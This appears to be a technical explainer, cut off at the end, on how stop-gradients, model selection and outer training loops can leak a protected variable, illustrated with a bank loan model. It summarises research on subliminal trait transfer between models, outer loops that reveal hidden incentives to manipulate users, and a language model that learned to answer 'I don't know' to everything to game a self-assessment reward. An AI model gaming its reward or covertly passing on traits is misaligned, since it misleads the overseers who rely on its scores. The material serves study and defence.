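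After training, most systems switch from batch statistics to stored averages, and these can also change a model without any gradient. In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, the researchers recomputed a trained classifier's stored averages on low-contrast pictures and left its weights alone. Its error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 23.4% to 39.7%. The bank could cause a similar shift if it passed extra people, selected by postcode, through the shared network just to train the branch head. Their incomes would move the averages that the loan score uses.

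Separate statistics can close this leak, but separate optimisers can't, because no optimiser is involved. The two sets of statistics must come from different people, and the bank must use the same arrangement in training and afterwards. A second detector in the same paper scored 39.1 when it handled its five sources of features consistently. It scored 34.1 when it normalised each source separately in training but used shared averages in testing, and 2.1 when it did the reverse. Group normalisation and similar methods are simpler, and they remove the dependence on the batch because they use only the numbers belonging to one example.

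### A second head that stays attached

A stop-gradient blocks only the gradients from its own head to the shared network. Suppose the bank adds another head that predicts how far each applicant will travel to a branch, and leaves out the stop-gradient because the head seems harmless. The new head's targets depend on the applicant's postcode, even though its inputs don't include it.

In the three-weight example, suppose this second head outputs r and has target v. Its gradient on θ is 2 × (r − v) × x, which is 4 when v = 1 and −4 when v = 3. Adding the main loss's gradient of −4 gives a total of 0 when v = 1 and −8 when v = 3. The stop-gradient on the original branch head is still working as intended.

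Separate optimisers or statistics would make no difference, because the second head's loss trains the shared weights directly. The bank would have to detach that head too or give it its own network.

Developers can see this leak by checking what each attached head predicts, but it is harder to spot when the targets look unrelated to the variable.

### Learning digits from outputs that are not digits

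In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning, and it trained only on the digit outputs. A second network, the student, started from the same random weights the teacher had started from and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

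The student's training included no digits or labels and put no gradient on its digit outputs. In an effect researchers call subliminal learning, it still classified an average of 55.28% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

It happens because both sets of outputs are computed from the same hidden layers. Learning digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which changed its extra outputs. To match those outputs, the student had to change its own hidden layers, and these tended to change in the same direction as the teacher's.

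A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose an extra output is the sum of two hidden weights, a + b, and learning digits raised the teacher's a by 3 and lowered its b by 1. The teacher's extra output is then 2 higher than the student's. To close the gap, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 1. The student's b moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's changes is still positive, at 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2.

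More generally, let d be the teacher's change in weights and let J describe how the extra outputs respond to small weight changes. The gap between the two networks' outputs is roughly Jd. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd, and the dot product of JᵀJd with d is the squared length of Jd. This can't be negative, so the first step moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to d. If the teacher started from different weights, the gap would also depend on that difference, and the argument would fail.

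This reasoning covers only the first step, so Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient from matching the extra outputs with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition at each step of the rest of training. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

To test whether such a slight overlap mattered, they subtracted the part of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two overlapped. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%. The whole effect had therefore come from a small but consistent overlap over about 300 updates.

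They also tried a penalty that kept the student's extra outputs close to their starting values early in training and then faded away. The penalty reduced the overlap at first, but final accuracy was still 48.97%.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, used nearly the same set-up and found that a student stayed at chance if it and its teacher had started from different random weights. Madl also measured the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change in weights. Changing the noise images to raise this cosine from 0.012 to 0.042 increased digit accuracy from 12% to 54%. When the teacher had learned scrambled labels, the student learned them too.

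The student has to be able to change its main weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student that could adjust only its biases, the constants a layer adds to its results, stayed near 10%.

### Different starting weights help less in language models

In language models, the effect doesn't require a shared start, though it is often much stronger with one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* gave teacher models a preference for a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on the numbers. The table shows results for the small Pythia models. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, counting only runs that beat every control.

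| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

For OLMo, another model family, the corresponding increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training text differed.

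Madl traced one route that doesn't need the teacher and student to share a starting point. Madl trained a teacher to favour the word "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's predictions with "seven" left out of the loss. The student's probability of saying "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Language models store related words in similar ways, so raising the probabilities of "six", "eight" and "nine" also raised that of "seven". When Madl also left out the 100 most similar words, which were in effect proxies on the output side, the increase shrank to 0.03.

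Testing only for the exact variable could miss part of what gets through. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Every student started from the same weights as its teacher.

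The bank's detached branch head would not cause this kind of transfer by itself. The risk arises if the bank trains a new loan model to copy an older one whose branch head was attached. Even outputs unrelated to branches could carry some of the old model's district patterns. Separate optimisers and statistics would not prevent this. New starting weights might prevent it in a small network, but the language-model results are a reason not to rely on them. It is safer to train the new model on actual repayments, without using the old model's outputs.

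### Blocking gradients by type of data

Some developers share a network on purpose and try to control which examples train which weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by switching stop-gradients on and off for each example. Examples about an unwanted topic train only a designated part of the network, which the developers delete after training.

The first experiment used a network that compresses pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. Gradients from pictures of 0 to 4 could pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from pictures of 5 to 9 only through the other 16. To test the split, the researchers trained a detached head on each half to reconstruct all ten digits. The head on the second half produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half lacked most of the information about those digits.

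A penalty supplemented the stop-gradients by pushing unneeded numbers towards zero. The penalty matters because features learned from one set of digits can also work for the other. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained on only one set could reconstruct the other quite well.

Routing can also change a learned objective. In a simple grid game, researchers wanted an agent to reach a diamond rather than a ghost. They could check which one it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they would check. Ordinary training penalised ghosts when the researchers could see them and rewarded every other arrival, so the agent learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares and seek nearby ones elsewhere. With routing, checked episodes trained either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the researchers used the diamond module afterwards. Routing with checks on 5%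 of squares worked about as well as the alternatives with six times as many.

The 2024 method still let some information through. It blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which protects the weights below them but not their outgoing weights. Suppose an activation is 2, its outgoing weight is 1, the target is 3 and the loss is squared error. The gradient on the outgoing weight is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4, with or without a stop-gradient on the activation.

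Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap by computing all gradients as usual, then setting those of the protected weights to zero before the optimiser used them. They tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Leaving the outgoing weights unprotected gave a worse trade-off between forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge than deleting the biology articles did. Protecting those weights as well gave a better trade-off than deletion, with a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the computing used in training.

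They also measured leakage in a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, so the masking didn't apply to it. After they deleted the designated weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and larger models leaked less.

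These figures measure how much the model retained from text that the masking missed, so they are not a leakage rate for a stop-gradient. The low rate is probably due to what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the designated weights have learned some Spanish from the labelled text, they help predict the unlabelled text too, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that the gradients from unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the designated weights.

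Separate modules can do worse than a shared network when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with a design that trained separate modules on stories about forests, then deleted those modules. The separate-module design failed at every level of labelling below 100%, because the other modules learned about forests from the unlabelled stories and could not use the forest modules during that training.

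The bank can't route gradients by type of data, because every applicant has a postcode and their repayment should train the loan model. It could still zero the branch loss's gradients for the shared weights, but the ordinary stop-gradient already does that, since the branch head has its own weights.

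## Do outer training loops undo a stop-gradient?

An outer training loop can undo a stop-gradient if its score depends on the prediction head. A stop-gradient only affects backpropagation, and a method that just runs the model and records a score doesn't use backpropagation. It therefore responds to every way the weights affect the score, including through the prediction head.

### Measuring a slope without backpropagation

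In the three-weight example with the head detached and v = 1, backpropagation gives a gradient of −4 on the shared weight θ, all of it from the main loss. We can also measure the slope of the two losses' sum directly, by computing that sum with θ slightly below and slightly above 1.

| θ | Main loss | Head loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 4.84 | 6.28 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 3.88 |

The sum falls by 2.4 while θ rises by 0.2, so the slope is −12, the same as the gradient with the head attached. The stop-gradient is still in the code, but it doesn't affect forward passes, and this measurement uses only forward passes. If v = 4, the sum is 2.08 at both values of θ, so the slope is 0, which again matches the gradient with the head attached.

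Leaving the head loss out of the score restores the separation in this example. The main loss falls from 1.44 to 0.64, a slope of −4 whatever the value of v. But leaving it out is not enough if the head's output enters the main loss. Suppose the bank multiplies the main loss by the detached branch forecast, as in the earlier example. When v = 1, backpropagation gives a slope of −12, but the measured slope is about −9.9 because raising θ also raises the forecast, which gives the remaining error more weight.

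Some designs would stop working under a method like this. An optimiser guided only by the loss would tend to settle on SimSiam's collapsed solution, because that solution minimises the loss. With the fine-tuning loss that Wu, Zhou and their co-authors built from a detached probability, it would make unlikely correct tokens even less likely.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies turn this kind of measurement into a training method. The software makes many copies of a model, adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

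new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × noise)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose there are two copies of the toy model, one with θ = 1.1 and one with θ = 0.9, and the score is minus the summed loss. The noise is +1 and −1 in units of 0.1, so the average is (−3.88 + 6.28) / 2 = 1.2. Dividing by the noise size of 0.1 gives a push of 12 towards a larger θ, which matches the attached gradient.

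Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, for a broad class of scores and with small enough noise, the update approaches the score's true derivative as the number of weights grows. That derivative includes the routes a stop-gradient would block. They also trained a small language model from scratch without backpropagation, using only whole-number arithmetic and up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per update. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by backpropagation.

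In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used the method to fine-tune every weight in language models of up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 copies per update. The task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the two methods within 3 to 4 points of each other. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the method's practical value as unclear, so most language model developers don't yet have to worry about this route.

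In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) give the best demonstration of the route in a language model. They asked a model a factual question and, in a separate run, whether it knew the answer. Backpropagation can't carry a gradient from one run to the other, so the self-assessment was in much the same position as a detached head. They used evolution strategies because these can score both runs together.

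A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded only for the accuracy of its self-assessment learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question, which let it predict its own failures perfectly. A stop-gradient may prevent AlphaFold 3 from similarly producing worse predictions that are easier to assess.

With a lower learning rate, the model still answered questions, but its accuracy fell from 42.86% to 35.69%. Part of that drop may come from using the same weights for answers and self-assessments, since ordinary fine-tuning on the self-assessments also lowered accuracy, to 38.82%. Adding correctness to the reward kept accuracy at 41.86% and improved the self-assessments more than any other method tested.

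Evolution strategies don't always exploit a reward more than gradient methods do. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but evolution strategies never did. Qiu and colleagues explain that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and an exploit usually stops working when the weights change slightly. The habit of saying "I don't know" probably survived such changes.

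The method also moves weights in directions that barely affect the score. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that it matched GRPO's accuracy with weight changes about 90 to 110 times as large. They attribute most of the extra movement to a random walk in these directions. After the method was used to train a model on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO had raised it slightly. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* attributes such losses mainly to overfitting, and reports that suitable settings largely prevented them. In the bank's case, a random walk would add noise to the loan scores but wouldn't push them consistently towards or against a district.

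### An outer loop around detached training

A bank that trains by backpropagation can run into the same problem through meta-learning, in which an outer loop learns how the inner loop should train. For example, the outer loop might learn the starting weights or the rule for updating them. The inner loop can apply the stop-gradient at every step while the outer loop uses the final score to make its own updates.

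Suppose we freeze the toy head's weights at 1 and train θ with the head detached and a learning rate of 0.01. Each step closes 8% of the gap between θ and 1.5, whatever the value of v. Now suppose an outer loop chooses the starting value of θ that gives the lowest summed loss after 20 steps. As before, that sum is lowest at θ = 1.75 when v = 1 and at θ = 1 when v = 4. About 19% of the starting gap remains after 20 steps, so the outer loop starts θ at about 2.8 when v = 1 and about −1.1 when v = 4.

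Each inner step still moves θ toward 1.5, and no gradient from the head reaches θ. But θ ends training at a value that depends on v, because the outer loop compensates for the inner loop's movement.

A longer inner loop makes this harder, so an outer loop has more influence when it can intervene often. After 100 steps, only 0.02% of the starting gap remains, and θ would have to start more than 1,000 away from 1.5 to end at 1.75.

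### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can restore a route that the inner loop leaves out. They did not use a literal stop-gradient, but their inner loop leaves out the effect of a learner's outputs on later data. This is the same kind of route that the stop-gradient blocked in the bank-run example.

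In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden, and the learner acts as though it did not exist. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show which incentives could be present. A stop-gradient can hide an incentive from gradient descent, but the incentive is still present and another optimiser could find it.

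Most of the experiments used population-based training as the outer loop. This method trains many learners at once. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly alters the learners' hyperparameters. Because it copies weights, it can spread a behaviour directly, whereas an ordinary hyperparameter search can only make the behaviour more likely to arise.

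Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can make its future easier by doing worse in the present. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, the next A will be exactly 0. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes A's variance from the error on the next step. Gradient descent reduces only the current error, so it should bring the prediction for B back to 0.

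The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes a full point from the next round's. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner is a single weight that sets the probability of defecting, and a policy-gradient rule trains it on the current reward alone. The designers want it to ignore the future, so it passes by defecting and fails if it mostly cooperates.

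Learners without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. Adding population-based training often caused failures, even though the loss, rewards and inner training rule were unchanged. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating. They were also more common with short intervals between outer-loop steps, which give the loop more chances to copy such a learner. Populations in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners.

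### Failures without a longer view

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer horizon than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy-gradient rule to maximise total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated more than they should, but only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive.

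However, population-based training also caused failures with an interval of one step, when it could not select for reward over a longer period. Even with longer intervals, it compared learners only by their reward in the last round. The failures likely occur because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore tends to be in the situation that gives more reward, so the outer loop favours it.

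Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round, both defect. The second learner earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated in the previous round, while the original defector earns −1/2 because it had defected. The outer loop therefore replaces the original defector with a copy of the second learner, which also defects.

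The example stops there, but under the same rules the cooperators soon do better. In the following round, both defectors follow a defection and earn −1/2, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then starts to replace defectors with cooperators, and within a few rounds everyone cooperates again.

This correlation may matter more than the longer time horizon in population-based training. If the longer horizon were the main cause of failures, we might expect longer intervals to produce more of them, but they produced fewer. The comparison is confounded, because longer intervals also mean fewer rounds of copying.

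A learner can fail even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to choose at random 10% of the time. In three of the five runs they show, it cooperated 80–90% of the time.

In those runs, the learner occasionally defected after cooperating, which earned it 1/2 and raised its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate was higher than the one for cooperating, the learner defected repeatedly and earned −1/2 each time. This lowered the estimate again, and the learner went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed near −0.07, so the learner didn't stick with either action for long.

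This failure was harder to produce than the five runs suggest. Of 30 runs, 10 ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, and only because the researchers started the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial first memory of a bad defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result still shows that configuring an algorithm to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if they did not exist.

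### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click on, and the site puts that article at the top. Seeing it there makes users of the visitor's type more interested in similar articles. Users who like what they see are more likely to return, so the mix of visitors changes too.

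The network could predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Its inner training optimises only for learning about users. The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks over the least accurate every 10 steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

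With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of visitors changed faster too. Interests also changed more overall. But some change was inevitable, because the simulation made users respond to whatever the site showed them. Most runs ended with one type of user dominating.

A recommender might change its users more simply because it is more accurate, so it is fairer to compare networks with the same accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less change in users than ordinary training below 60% accuracy, and with more change only above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive. The pattern held across various settings, as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of visitors changed faster than their interests.

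### Moving learners between environments

Context swapping, the proposed remedy, stops a learner from benefiting from changes it has made to its environment. The software runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit therefore goes to whichever learner arrives next.

Suppose half the learners always cooperate and half always defect. Without swapping, a cooperator earns 0 and a defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. If swapping makes the previous move equally likely to be cooperation or defection, a cooperator averages −1/2 and a defector averages 0, so the outer loop copies the defector, as the designers want.

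In both tests, swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of learners with no outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperating in all 30 runs. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, swapping had no clear effect on how far users changed under population-based training, and it made learning harder for networks without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so a network that predicts well in one copy may predict badly in the next. Swapping therefore depends on the copies staying similar, which is hard to arrange when the networks' outputs change them.

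Swapping would not help with the bank's summed score either, because a loan model would carry the branch head's error into every environment, where the outer loop would still count it.

### From toy problems to real training

The prisoner's dilemma experiment shows what an outer loop can do, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The researchers gave the learner only one weight to adjust and made the exploit easy to find. They also used much larger populations than most developers of large models could afford.

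Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic example in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They note that developers have rarely used population-based training to post-train language models. They trained groups of 8 models with 4 or 9 billion weights each. A model that fell far behind on a separate set of validation tasks received a stronger model's weights and optimiser state. This happened 82 times in one run with 8 models and 180 times in a run with 16.

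On a set of logic puzzles, eight independent models that started from poorly chosen settings reached an average accuracy of 40.87%. Copying weights between models without changing the hyperparameters raised this to 70.07%, and changing the hyperparameters as well raised it to 76.40%. An outer loop with that much influence could also spread an unwanted behaviour if that behaviour raised the validation score.

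The outer loop could also adjust the evaluation temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words during tests. Gradient training never used this setting. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, average accuracy was 60.57% and 59.76% in two runs that could change the temperature, and 58.60% in a run that could not. The difference is small and may be partly chance, but it fits the general pattern that an outer loop can use any setting that affects its score.

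These experiments did not test for the failure that Krueger and colleagues found. The models worked on fixed sets of tasks, so one model's answers could not make later tasks easier. Because that incentive was absent, the results don't show whether large models would act on it.

Since the 2020 paper, AI safety researchers have debated what outer loops select for. Some argue that these loops only preserve behaviours that scored well in the past, and need not produce a model that plans ahead. Others argue that a model which can predict the consequences of its actions will often score higher, so selection will favour it. The toy results don't settle this, because a learner with one weight can't plan, but they do show that the failure can happen without planning.

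The same incentive could arise at the bank without any branch head. The bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, so a model that rejects applicants who are hard to predict will have easier records to predict later. If an outer loop compares loan models, each on the records its own decisions produced, it may favour models that reject applicants from whole districts. The bank can avoid that particular incentive by scoring every model on the same set of past loans, chosen before any model made a decision.

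## How much can hyperparameter search and model selection do alone?

Hyperparameter search and model selection can change what a model relies on as much as a new training method can, even if the variable that guides the choice is never used to compute a gradient. In one experiment, choosing the settings by a different score raised a model's accuracy on its worst-performing group from 40.6% to 81.1%.

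Population-based training copies weights between models while they train. Most developers simply train several models, compare them on held-out data and keep one.

### One method tuned two ways

Classifiers often learn shortcuts that work for most examples and fail for a small group. In CelebA, a standard test of this, a model has to tell whether the person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair. Only about 2% of the men are blond, so a model can score well by treating signs that a person is male as evidence against blond hair. It then does badly on blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training pictures. In Waterbirds, another standard test, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water.

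In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy that needs no group labels during training. They first trained an ordinary model briefly. Such a model tends to learn the shortcut first, so its mistakes include many of the pictures where the shortcut fails. On CelebA, blond men were about ten times as common among the mistakes as in the training data. The researchers then trained a second model from scratch on the same pictures, repeating each of the first model's mistakes 50 times for CelebA and 100 times for Waterbirds.

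The method has several settings: how long the first model trains, how often to repeat the examples it got wrong, the learning rate, the stopping time and the strength of regularisation, here a penalty that keeps weights small. Developers choose them by comparing results on a held-out validation set. Only the validation set needs group labels.

Liu and colleagues chose the settings once by average accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy, and did the same for two other methods that use no group labels in training. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. CVaR DRO concentrates training on the examples with the highest current losses. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test pictures.

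| Method | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 40.6% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 24.4% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| CVaR DRO | 36.1% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 75.9% |

None of these runs used group labels to compute gradients. For each method and dataset, the only difference was the score used to choose the settings.

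Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and more passes through the data. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for worst-group accuracy, the best settings for both datasets were the lowest learning rate and the strongest penalty available. Those settings gave an average accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 95.6% for ordinary training, so a search for the best average accuracy would not have selected them.

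Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% on CelebA and 72.6% on Waterbirds when its hyperparameters were tuned for the worst group. Both figures are higher than those for Just Train Twice tuned for average accuracy, so Just Train Twice didn't help unless group labels also guided the choice of hyperparameters.

These researchers wanted the group labels to influence the model, while the bank wants to keep postcodes out, but in both cases the information can influence the model through the choice of settings.

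### Labels for choosing and labels for training

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and ran each five times. Some methods used group labels during training. For example, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high current losses, and another method discards data until every group is the same size.

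The researchers report each method's best worst-group accuracy and how far it fell when they chose models by average accuracy instead. This table gives these figures for four of the methods, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Group labels used in training? | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 54.4% | 74.1% |
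| Group DRO | Yes | 65.6% | 80.5% |
| Equal-sized groups | Yes | 68.4% | 78.8% |

Ordinary training reached 73.5% when group labels were used only to select the model, while group DRO reached 65.6% when they were used only for training. Across all seven methods, selecting models by average accuracy lowered the score by 10.4 to 24.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

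Their search also suggests that the special methods may add less than earlier results implied. Ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA's worst group, far above the 47.2% in the earlier paper and slightly above the 75.6% they got with Just Train Twice. One likely reason for the gap with the earlier paper is that they searched more widely. Their best settings for ordinary training, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.1, were not among the three pairs that Liu and colleagues tried on CelebA.

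Regularisation and stopping time seem to account for much of the effect. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 6.5 to 12 points for six of the seven methods. The seventh, which makes the groups equal in size, lost only 1.5 points. A bank that assumes these settings don't affect fairness could easily leave this route open.

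### Why average accuracy rejects the better model

Suppose a shortcut works for 95% of examples. Model A relies on it and gets 99% of those examples right, but only 50% of the others. Model B relies on it less and gets 95% and 85% right. If the validation set has the same mix of examples, A's average is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 50 = 96.6%, and B's is 94.5%. Selecting the model with the best average therefore means choosing A, although B is 35 percentage points more accurate on the examples where the shortcut fails.

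Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* that the choice of when to stop training can make this worse. As their network learned to do without the shortcut, its accuracy on the majority of examples fell for a while before recovering. Average accuracy fell too, so a rule that stops training when the average stops improving could end the run just as the model was getting better on the minority.

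They measure the cost of choosing without group labels with a ratio called the price of unawareness:

price = best worst-group accuracy of any candidate ÷ worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the best average

A ratio of 1 means that group labels would not have improved the choice. The numerator uses the candidate that scored best on the test set, partly by luck, so the ratio can somewhat overstate how much a developer would gain from having group labels.

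On five image datasets, the performance-loss ratio was between 1.00 and 1.12 for ordinary training and between 1.08 and 1.36 for Just Train Twice. For Learning from Failure, it was 5.26 on an artificial task where a digit's colour nearly always indicated the correct answer, and between 1.29 and 1.68 on the other datasets. Methods with special settings for reducing bias tended to lose more performance because the search could select values that switched the correction off. For instance, Just Train Twice becomes ordinary training if misclassified examples are repeated only once.

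For Just Train Twice, choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy sometimes gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing them at random. The settings with the best average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while the mean over all the settings tried was 49.6% and 41.1%.

The figure of 1.25 for Just Train Twice on CelebA is much lower than the twofold difference that Liu and colleagues found. The two results are only roughly comparable, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and 15% of the training pictures. They also fixed the learning rate and regularisation at values chosen for ordinary training, which left fewer models to choose from. Even their best candidate reached only about 47%, so fixing those settings may have excluded the good models from the search.

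A validation set can also leak group information when nobody looks at the group labels. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each type appear in front of water and half in front of land, so selecting by average accuracy already favours models that ignore the background. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed this advantage by reweighting the pictures to match the training data. The bank would introduce a similar leak if it drew equal numbers of validation applicants from every district. Postcodes would then influence the settings even if nobody calculated a score by district.

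### Worst-group tuning needs enough data

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy score because it depends on the smallest groups. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a prediction task with overlapping groups, designed so that different settings would minimise the total loss and the worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning for either loss lowered that loss. With 260 points, tuning for the worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one randomised method it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss. They advise developers with little validation data to tune on the total loss, even if they care about the worst group.

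The amount of validation data needed depends on the task. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 pictures, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9%. When they halved that smaller set, it dropped to 76.0%. Some groups would then have had only about seven pictures, so one extra mistake would change such a group's accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was still 993 pictures, and performance did not drop.

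This noise limits a small district's effect on the bank's loan model. A district with seven validation applicants could change which settings are chosen, but the direction of the change would depend mostly on which seven people were in the sample. A difference shared by thousands of applicants would affect the choice much more consistently.

### Tuning on the test questions

Choosing settings on the test data can make a method appear to solve a problem when it has only adapted to that test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes this happening with VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about images on which Cadene and colleagues tested RUBi. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and the paper reports that almost all methods built for it used the test set to choose settings or stopping times.

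VQA-CP divides questions between training and testing by their first few words and their answers, so the answer frequencies in training are roughly the inverse of those in testing. A model can exploit this inversion without using the images.

Suppose that for one type of question, 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no". Inverting each frequency and rescaling gives 10% "yes" and 90% "no". If the test answers follow these new frequencies exactly, guessing at random with the same frequencies will be right 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Guessing with the training frequencies would be right 18% of the time.

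On the real dataset, random answers drawn from the inverted frequencies scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on questions with numerical answers. Both scores beat every published method in the paper's comparison, including RUBi, whose gains came mostly from these two kinds of question. On all other questions, the random answers were almost never right.

The inverted frequencies were a deliberate trick, but ordinary tuning can produce a similar result by accident. The researchers added a penalty to a standard model to discourage it from answering correctly when shown the wrong picture. The penalty's only setting is its strength.

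| Model | VQA-CP test, all questions | VQA-CP test, other than yes/no and number | Held-out training data, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
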